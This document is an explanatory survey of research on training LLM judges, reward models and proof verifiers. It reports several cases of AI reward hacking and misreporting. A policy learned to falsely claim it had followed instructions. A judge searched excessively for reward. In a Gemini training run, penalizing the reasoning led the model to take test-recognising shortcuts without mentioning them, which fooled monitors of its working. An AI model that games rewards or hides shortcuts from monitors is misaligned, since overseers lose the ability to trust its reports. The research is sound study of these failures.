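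### Training the judge to extract and grade

An ordinary chat model does this job poorly, so Yu and colleagues trained a model for it. They sampled responses, had several frontier models, the teachers, apply the rubric to each, and took the median credit for every criterion as the label. If three teachers gave 0, 1 and 1, the label would be 1. The median limits the effect of a single outlier, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the teachers share. For verifiable criteria, Yu and colleagues also kept the value extracted by a teacher whose credit matched the median.

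The judge was then trained by reinforcement learning with two rewards. The format reward is 1 if the output is valid JSON (a structured text format that programs can read) and every required field has the right type, and 0 otherwise. The content reward is the average over all criteria. Code checks the extracted values and, for fuzzy criteria, compares the judge's credit with the label. Neither reward assesses the judge's written reasoning.

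The test set had 1,000 responses and 3,148 criteria, of which 1,910 were verifiable. "Right procedure" in the table means the judge extracted a value when it should have and called the correct checking function. The figures are percentages.

| Judge | Right procedure | Extracted values | Credit on fuzzy criteria | All criteria | Responses with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
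| Supervised fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100.0 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

Most of the improvement came with fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning outperformed fine-tuning by 1.7 points on fuzzy credit, or about 21 of 1,238 criteria, and by 0.2 points on extracted values. Yu and colleagues suggest that the judge learned to reason about the rubric instead of imitating its teachers. The test can't confirm this, because its labels also come from the votes of frontier models, and a judge that learned the teachers' shared mistakes would score well on it.

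Even the best judge made at least one error on about one response in eight. To see which errors a policy might exploit, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty responses, including some designed to win undeserved credit. The last three columns give false-positive rates.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
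| Targets and images not hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No code checks | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary responses, the judge without code checks was slightly more accurate, so it would have scored higher on a standard test. Its weakness appears only on the faulty responses. The full method is still far from secure, with false-positive rates on adversarial responses of 21.4 percent for verifiable criteria and 13.7 percent for fuzzy ones. Exact code checks don't help if the judge extracts an answer that the response never stated.

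### Effects on the policy

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model for text and images, on three datasets. The starting model averaged 73.5 percent on 15 benchmarks. Training on the three datasets with rewards for the outcome alone raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 percent, while the rubric method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 percent. For both methods, the team reported the checkpoint with the highest benchmark average, which somewhat inflates all six scores.

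The rubric method added between 0.8 and 1.7 points, but the comparison changes the rubrics, the judge and the way scores combine into a reward all at once. Yu and colleagues did not train one policy with the fine-tuned judge and another with the one trained with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether raising credit accuracy from 91.4 to 93.1 percent improved the policy.

A strong judge can also teach constraints without any code. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to grade all the criteria for a response in one call. They work at Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. Their reward combines the share of criteria met, c, with a bonus for meeting all of them:

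reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

Here a is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. A response that meets two of three criteria earns 0.44, and one that meets all three earns 1. The judge is instructed not to treat a response's own claim to have met a criterion as evidence.

This training raised the policy's IFBench score from 72.3 to 76.8 percent. Programs grade IFBench, so the gain cannot come from exploiting a judge model's errors. But this was the smallest of the policy's gains on four instruction benchmarks. Scores on the other three, all graded by a language model, rose by 7.7 to 8.3 points. Mehta and Chen did not train a version with code checks, which might have raised the IFBench score further.

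## Judges that call tools: TIR-Judge and OpenRM

Yu and colleagues' judge passed extracted values to functions its developers had written in advance, so it could run only the checks they had foreseen. Other judges write a new program for each judgment, or search for evidence before deciding.

### What a judge misses when it only reads

Counting letters is hard for a language model because it receives text as tokens, not single letters, and has to keep a running total in prose. Arithmetic is unreliable because the model predicts the digits of a result instead of computing them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, quote a response in which $120,000 grows to $336,960.71 in 30 years at 3 percent interest. The correct figure is $291,271.50, but the wrong one looks just as plausible to anyone who doesn't do the calculation.

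On factual questions the judge depends on its memory, which may lack obscure details and holds nothing from after its training data ends.

### One judgment by TIR-Judge

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run Python code. In one example, a user asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times, and the judge has to choose between two responses.

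The judge first writes down that it needs to check the capitals and the number of O's. It then writes a short program that counts the O's in each letter and tests whether the text equals its own upper-case version. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the judge's context. Letter A has 58 O's and is all in capitals, while letter B has 60 but has some lower-case text, so the judge picks A. If the output had not settled the question, the judge could have reasoned further and run more code, up to a total of three runs.

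Qwen3-8B, the model this judge was trained from, made the same comparison by reading. It counted 23 O's in A and 20 in B and concluded that both letters failed. It then chose B for having more O's, although it had counted more in A.

### Training the judge to use code

Xu and colleagues trained the judge with reinforcement learning on pairs and longer lists of responses with a known preference. The reward is

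R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9g)

where R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The term g is 1 if the output has the right format and all code runs without errors within the limit of three calls, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with faulty code therefore earns 0.1.

That penalty becomes severe when the training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares judgments within a group. If four of eight judgments earn 1, two reach the right verdict with broken code, and two are wrong, their advantages are +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10 respectively. Training therefore discourages a right verdict with broken code almost as strongly as a wrong one.

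For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, g is 1 only if the judge uses no tool, so the judge learns when not to use the interpreter as well as how to use it.

The training set has about 26,000 examples: roughly 8,000 on mathematics, 6,500 on programming, 3,600 on other reasoning, 3,300 on instruction following, 4,000 on helpfulness and 1,000 on safety. Nearly half are pointwise, where the judge scores each response from 1 to 10, and nearly half are pairwise. The rest are listwise, where the judge picks the best of several responses. In pointwise training, the judge is rewarded if it gives the preferred response the higher score. Training on chat alone or on reasoning alone transferred poorly to other tasks.

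Xu and colleagues trained two versions. They first trained TIR-Judge-Distill to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used reinforcement learning. They trained TIR-Judge-Zero without a teacher, starting with reinforcement learning. They then sampled four judgments per prompt from the model and, among those with a correct verdict, valid format and working code, kept one per prompt, favoring short judgments with few tool calls. They fine-tuned the original model on this set and applied reinforcement learning again, running the whole cycle twice.

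TIR-Judge-Zero, the version trained without a teacher, did better than the version with one on most benchmarks at 4B parameters, but at 8B neither led consistently in pairwise judging. In a listwise test, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 73.4 percent and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5 percent.

### How much of the gain comes from code

Xu and colleagues report that TIR-Judge beat text-only reasoning judges by up to 6.4 percent in pointwise judging and 7.7 percent in pairwise judging. The text-only judges also differ from TIR-Judge in training data and often in base model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the tool. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent. PPE Correctness covers responses known to be right or wrong, and the second column gives accuracy on its instruction-following part. The RRM models are judges trained to reason in text.

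| Judge | PPE Correctness | Instruction following | CodeJudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 65.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, given the tool | 65.7 | 60.8 | 54.9 | 86.2 |
| RRM-7B | 65.4 | 53.6 | 63.4 | 82.2 |
| RRM-32B | 75.3 | 60.2 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7 | 80.8 | 69.3 | 89.1 |

Giving an untrained model the interpreter made little difference on average and lowered its accuracy at judging code. After training, the 8B judge beat the 32B text-only judge by 20 points on instruction following, where programs can check many of the constraints, but lost to it on CodeJudgeBench and RewardBench.

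In a controlled experiment that better isolates the tool's effect, Xu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution turned off. The judge that could run code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, so the tool accounts for part of the gain on those tasks. The text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety.

TIR-Judge can also pick the best of several finished solutions. Qwen2.5-32B solved 3 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition in a single attempt. When it made 16 attempts at each problem, the 8B TIR-Judge picked a correct solution for 13 problems by comparing attempts in pairs, and RRM-7B did so for 8. Xu and colleagues leave the use of TIR-Judge in policy training to future work.

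### OpenRM: searching before comparing

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B judge, OpenRM, to search Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers before choosing between two long answers. Searching lets it check facts that a Python interpreter can't, such as those in a report on Romanian history. The judge reads the question and both answers, writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or decides.

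Preferences between such answers are expensive to collect, because annotators would have to check many facts. Hu, Shi and colleagues instead generated them with a language model. The model wrote a question that a given document could answer, then answered it twice, once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document became the preferred response, and the other became the rejected one. This gave 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs on general knowledge, science and medicine.

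OpenRM's reward depends on both the verdict and the choice of tool. A correct verdict receives 1, plus 0.5 if the judge chose the appropriate tool. A wrong verdict receives 0, however well the judge searched. When Hu, Shi and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching and became less accurate. When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong verdict, it searched far too much, which they describe as reward hacking by the judge.

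On the test pairs, OpenRM chose the preferred answer 91.3 percent of the time. RM-R1, a text-only reasoning judge, reached 68.0 percent after training on the same data. Search alone helped much less, raising GPT-4o from 54.1 to 62.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 from 58.3 to 63.2 percent.

OpenRM's 23-point lead over RM-R1 can't be credited to search alone, because the two judges also differ in training method. The way the pairs were made may also reveal which answer is better. In one published example, the answer written without the document opens by saying that "the provided information does not discuss" the subject, and a judge could learn to reject such answers without checking any facts. OpenRM also scored 91 percent on medical questions, although neither of its search tools specializes in medicine.

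Even when OpenRM searches, the results may not affect its verdict. In a case that Hu, Shi and colleagues present as a success, the question was how foreign influences shaped Romania's culture. The judge called answer A more detailed before it searched. The search returned material on Slavic influences, and the judge then chose A for the same reason as before.

On two benchmarks unlike its training data, OpenRM averaged 78.5 percent, against 78.1 for RRM-7B, which had 15 times as many training examples.

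Hu, Shi and colleagues also used OpenRM to select responses and training data. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, it picked the response labeled as better 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 for RM-R1. They then trained a 7B policy with DPO on the pairs each judge selected. The policy's average on three knowledge benchmarks was 45.9 percent before training, 47.1 with RM-R1's pairs and 48.0 with OpenRM's. The extra 0.9 points may come from search or from OpenRM's different training data.

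### Tools during policy training

ReVeR, Liu and Wang's rubric judge, provides rewards during policy training. One 4B model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and another judges each response separately, running up to three Python programs. The rubric contains hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as clarity. Each hard rule that a response meets adds 1 to the reward, while all the principles together add less than 1, so a response that meets more hard rules always scores higher.

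In one example, the response had to contain the letter P at least 15 times. ReVeR's program counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other. In all its runs, Rubric-ARM-8B, a text-only judge with the same rule in its rubric, preferred the response with 13.

Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against several judges. MulDimIF is another test of following constraints, and the last column shows how often the policy broke its capitalization rules. All figures are percentages.

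| Judge used in training | IFEval, strict | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Capitalization failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 4 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 34 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 63 |
| ReVeR | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 7 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 4 |

The policy trained against Rubric-ARM-8B learned to claim that it had followed the instructions, although such a claim cannot change a count returned by a program. It ended 56 of 541 IFEval responses with an explicit claim of this kind, compared with 1 for the starting model and 2 for each ReVeR policy.

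The capitalization results suggest that code helped, since a program can check case exactly. But ReVeR also differs from the methods it was compared with in its rubrics, training data and use of pointwise judging. Liu and Wang did not train a policy against ReVeR with the interpreter turned off, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the interpreter.

*RLAR* (2026) comes closer to isolating the benefit of code to the policy. The system chooses or builds a reward tool for each kind of prompt, including programs that check answers. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 policies trained without these programs did significantly worse on school math and coding, so in this case the benefit on those tasks did come from code. Chat and translation depended instead on rewards from language models.

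### Searching a shop's catalog

Neither code nor general knowledge can settle some shopping questions, such as whether a charger fits a particular phone. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The judge compares two responses against a weighted rubric that it derives from the shopper's requests and past behavior. An optional extension lets it search product information and customer reviews.

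To teach the judge when to search, Sun and colleagues had a stronger model judge each training case with and without the search results. They labeled a search as needed if the results supplied a decisive missing fact. The judge loses a point if it searches unnecessarily or skips a needed search. It gains a point if it makes a needed search and then reaches the right verdict.

The table shows results for the 27B judge on 373 comparisons labeled by experts. A comparison counts as correct only if the judge gets it right with the responses in both orders.

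| Search during judging | Trained to search | Accuracy (%) | Judgments with a search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 82.6 | 0 |
| None | Yes | 83.4 | 0 |
| When the judge chooses | No | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| When the judge chooses | Yes | 87.4 | 22.1 |
| Always, two searches | Yes | 87.1 | 100 |

Here the gain clearly comes from the tool, because the same model scores about 4 points higher (14 or 15 comparisons) when it can search. Training the judge to search added only 1.1 points (4 comparisons) but cut the number of searches by more than three quarters.

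Sun and colleagues also used their judge to train the shopping assistant with GRPO, and the assistant's offline score rose from 0.653 to 0.728. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, it reached 0.715. In a 14-day test on Taobao, an assistant trained with E-GenRM raised the rate of effective help by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33. These results don't show that search helps, because the judge in the offline comparison is listed as plain E-GenRM-27B, and Sun and colleagues treat retrieval as a separate extension.

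### When tools make a judge worse

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, tried adding tools to their judge. Accuracy rose significantly on mathematics, code and factual questions but fell on general chat. They give no figures, but the pattern matches the controlled experiment with TIR-Judge, where the text-only version was slightly better on chat. Neither paper explains the loss. Perhaps a judge with an interpreter gives too much weight to whatever it can measure.

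CE-RM-4B is a judge without tools. It writes its criteria from the prompt alone and applies them to every response. It averaged 77.4 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for TIR-Judge-Zero 4B, which started from the same Qwen model. On PPE Correctness, where code should help most, the two were nearly equal at 69.7 and 69.8. These results suggest that better criteria can matter more than an interpreter on a mixture of tasks, but they do not show that tools lowered TIR-Judge's average, because the judges' training data also differ.

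CE-RM-4B also worked in policy training. With groups of eight responses, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 66.5 to 77.6.

### What tools cost and what they return

TIR-Judge-Zero 8B took 29 hours to train on eight GPUs and cost an estimated $690. The version trained with a teacher model took 11 hours and cost about $340, including fees for the teacher. Xu and colleagues found that running code did not make TIR-Judge slower than the text-only judges they tested, because it had been trained on short judgments with few tool calls.

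Policy training can still require many tool calls. Liu and Wang sampled 240 responses per update, so their judge could run up to 720 programs per update, each limited to three seconds. Taobao's judge would need about 1,900 searches to judge 1,000 comparisons in both orders before its training, and about 440 after.

Tool use can also keep a judge from reaching a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.4 to 90.1 percent when it could run code. Xu and colleagues attribute such declines to excessive tool calls, which made the model hit the limit and sometimes fail to finish.

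Programs often fail, too. When Liu and Wang had a stronger model write example judgments for training, 29 percent of its program calls ended in an error or ran out of time. Their judge can repair a failed program if it has calls left. If it still lacks the evidence to check a hard rule, it has to mark the rule as broken, so a good response can lose a point because of a bug in the judge's code.

A program that runs may still check the wrong thing. In the example of the letter to a friend, TIR-Judge's code counted only capital O's, although the user had asked for the letter O. This made no difference because letter B had 60 capital O's, but the code would have wrongly failed a letter with 30 capital and 20 small O's.

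Search results can be wrong or out of date. OpenRM searches a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so a response that correctly describes a later event may contradict the evidence the judge finds. If the judge relies on that evidence, it rewards outdated answers, and the policy learns to give them.

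## Grading the reasoning: DeepSeekMath-V2 and rationale supervision

Training rewarded the judge OpenRM for its verdict and its choice of tool, but not for its reasoning. Developers can also reward reasoning, and the effect depends on the reasoning's purpose. When a user asks for a mathematical proof, the reasoning is the answer. A policy's working, the text it writes before its answer, is only a way to reach that answer. A judge is a separate model from the policy, and its rationale supports its verdict on the policy's response.

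### A verifier for proofs

A policy can reach the right numerical answer through invalid reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists the flaws it finds before scoring the proof. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

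For training data, the team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians scored a random sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematicians' score. R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof earns half the reward.

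This reward doesn't depend on which flaws the verifier lists. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof by induction a 0 because it never establishes its base case. A verifier that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, even if the flaw it reports is a division by zero that never occurs. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to read the verifier's analysis and check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on sample analyses graded by mathematicians. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

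The second check raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. The true gain in quality may be smaller, because the meta-verifier measured it and the verifier had just been trained to score well with the meta-verifier.

### From verifier to prover

The verifier's score becomes the reward for a second model, the prover, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to check its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a self-analysis after each proof, in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

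R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

In this formula, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the score for the prover's self-analysis, which is rated the same way the meta-verifier rates the verifier's analysis. The table assumes correct formatting, and it assumes m = 1 except where it gives a limit.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
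|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover can learn from this reward even when it solves nothing. If all eight of its proofs of a theorem fail and it admits this in only one self-analysis, that response gets a reward of 0.24 and the others get 0. Standard GRPO then gives the honest response an advantage of 2.65. The reward for admitting failure is still smaller than the reward for making progress, because a proof with only minor errors gets at least 0.38 regardless of the self-analysis.

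As the prover improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier needs new training examples. Labeling these by hand became slow, so the team automated it. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, and whenever it reports a flaw in an analysis, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the flaw is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If they confirm no flaws, the label is 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

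If each analysis has a 20 percent chance of detecting a subtle flaw, 16 independent analyses have a 97 percent chance of detecting it at least once. But repeated runs of the same model are not fully independent. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, proofs with only that kind of flaw get the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

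### What the prover achieved

Mathematicians graded the finished model's proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90.

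To reach these scores, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analyzed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then used the reported flaws to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The scores therefore reflect both training with the verifier and searching with it. No prover trained in another way went through the same search.

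On 91 easier problems without such a search, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, which favors a prover trained to score well with it. The contest grades are better evidence because people gave them. The proofs of all 20 fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. This suggests that few flawed proofs passed, at least on these 24 contest problems with many checks per proof.

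### A penalty on the working

In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

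The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the run, solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the working, so anyone who monitored only for these terms would have mistakenly seen a large improvement.

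If the 26 percent increase applies to all shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. The penalty would then have changed the model's wording much more than its behavior. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the working, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

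This result does not count against grading proofs. A policy can avoid a penalty on its working by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the second is often easier. A monitor uses the working only as evidence of how the policy reached its answer, and the penalty made that evidence worse. With a proof, the user wants the text itself. If a prover deletes a sentence admitting a gap, the gap is still in the proof, where the verifier or a mathematician can find it. A prover may learn to disguise gaps so well that the verifier misses them, but a better reader can still find them in the text.

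DeepSeek also rewards the prover for admitting that a proof has failed, whereas Google accidentally penalized its model for mentioning a shortcut.

### Right answers without checkable reasoning

Rewarding only the final answer avoids this pressure on the reasoning, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning explains the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of the reasoning before and after such training.

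The first measure, causal importance, is how much the answer depends on the working. The researchers cut the working off after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full working. They average the difference over all cut-off points. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 before it starts reasoning and 0.96 at the end, causal importance is close to zero.

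The second, sufficiency, measures whether a reader could follow the working to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because working with missing steps can pass.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, using programs to check the answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On one puzzle, where the model must apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers, it became more accurate while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate grids. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

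One explanation is that the model didn't need to reason on many of these puzzles. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by training a second copy to answer immediately. On puzzles where the working ended up scoring low on both measures, the copy did about 5 points better than the model that reasoned. On the others, it did about 18 points worse. The models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters and no earlier training in long reasoning, so the declines may not carry over to large reasoning models. Still, a judge that checks only the final answer gives the same kind of reward as these programs, and does just as little to constrain the working.

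Before reinforcement learning on eight puzzles where both measures had been near zero, the researchers trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. By the end of training, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Final accuracy also improved with more examples.

Adding either measure to the reward also raised scores on both measures without lowering accuracy. A policy could have raised its sufficiency score by restating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and measured again.

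These extra rewards also influence the written reasoning, but they favor clearer steps instead of penalizing an admission, and they carry a milder form of the same risk. A policy might learn to write steps that lead to the answer but are not how it found the answer, and sufficiency would not detect this. Causal importance is harder to satisfy with wording alone because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. Neither measure tests whether a policy would mention a shortcut.

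### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

StepFun's MetaRM penalizes judges that reach a correct preference through bad reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this problem is by comparing judges' reasons with those of human experts.

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset whose annotators explain their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped general remarks. The judge under test lists its own reasons, usually five, and picks a winner. Another language model then matches the two lists, using each reason at most once so that one broad remark cannot count for several human reasons. The judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that its list matches.

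In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the annotator took to mean characters. The annotator preferred response B for four reasons: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were B's emoji, clear labels and a heading stating fewer than 100 characters, which matched none of the annotator's four. The larger o3 checked the lengths and the name and matched three of the annotator's reasons, for a score of 0.75.

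Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models. The verdicts of o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but fell well behind in consistency. The best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. A judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the annotator left out, so this score doesn't mean that 60 percent of their reasons were bad. Two careful people might also list different reasons, and without a figure for their agreement it is hard to say how far 0.4 is from the best possible score.

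The ranking of models seems fairly robust. Replacing the model that matches reasons barely changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative writing comparisons by different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

Wang, Liu and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in these experiments suggests such a plan, and a learned preference for emoji and tidy labels would explain o3-mini's behavior.

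### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge on its reasons as well as its verdict by multiplying two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is average precision, an information retrieval measure that is higher when matching items are nearer the top of a list. For each reason that matches a human one, they calculate the fraction of reasons up to and including that one that match. They then add these fractions and divide by the number of human reasons.

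If the annotator gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first, third and fourth match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.60. If the three matching reasons came last, it would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0 in either case. Extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward, so it does little to discourage padding. However, the consistency tests limit the length of the list, so longer lists can't explain the improvement on those tests.

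The researchers compared this reward with one based only on the verdict, using the same base models and training procedure. The table shows percent accuracy on two benchmarks for judges.

| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

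Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of the judges' reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent with verdicts alone and fell close to zero with the combined reward. On creative writing, which was not the source of the training reasons, consistency fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with verdicts alone and stayed about level, at 0.25, with the combined reward.

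A rationale is also text that a model writes before its answer, so Google's experience raises the possibility that a judge could learn to recite the reasons people give and still decide on other grounds. Rationale consistency would not detect this, because it compares lists of reasons without testing whether the verdict depends on them. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge did produce verdicts that contradicted its rationale. The large gains on JudgeBench with the combined reward suggest that the better reasons helped the judge decide, but they don't prove it.

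The researchers then trained two policies from the same starting model, one against each version of the 30B judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 with the judge trained on verdicts alone and to 69.1 with the judge trained on verdicts and reasons. On hard prompts, it rose from 12.6 to 19.1 and 21.2 respectively, but the confidence intervals of the last two overlap. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain implicit constraints, such as required elements, which a judge that checks evidence enforces better. The judge trained on verdicts and reasons also gave more accurate verdicts, which may explain its policy's gains better than the reasons do. Both judges reason before deciding, so the comparison does not show whether judges that reason train better policies than judges that don't.

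### Checking one criterion at a time

Reasons written by people are expensive to collect. STEP-GRM instead gets its supervision from other models. This judge, from Chen and colleagues, writes criteria for each prompt and compares two responses on each criterion. A large Qwen model wrote example evaluations, and the team kept those that picked the same winner as the preference label.

From these examples the team trained a separate 4B model, called a probe, to compare two responses on a single criterion and answer "A", "B" or "tie". The probe never sees the judge's other criteria or its overall winner. If the judge prefers response A and therefore declares A the winner on clarity, accuracy and tone alike, the probe may find that B was clearer and that the two were equal in tone. The judge would then agree with the probe on one criterion out of three. Its reward is

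R = R_out + R_crit + 0.2 × R_fmt

where R_out is 1 for the right winner, R_crit is the share of criteria on which the judge agrees with the probe, and R_fmt rewards the correct format.

Because the judge chooses its own criteria, it could earn R_crit by writing easy ones, so a further training signal addresses the choice of criteria. The judge model computes the probability of each token in its evaluation twice, once with the original prompt and once with a good reference rubric added. Tokens that the rubric makes more probable get more weight in training, and the judge gradually learns to write criteria like those in the rubric without seeing it.

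The next table shows results on HelpSteer3 in percent. "Criteria" measures how well the judge's criteria match human reasons, and "Criterion verdicts" measures how often the judge's verdict is right on the matching criteria.

| Training | Overall winner | Criteria | Criterion verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Then reward for the winner only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
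| Full method without reference rubrics | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Full method without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Full method | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner made it more accurate overall but made its reasoning worse, as Wang, Liu and colleagues had also found. As intended, reference rubrics mainly improved the choice of criteria, and the probe mainly improved the verdict on each criterion.

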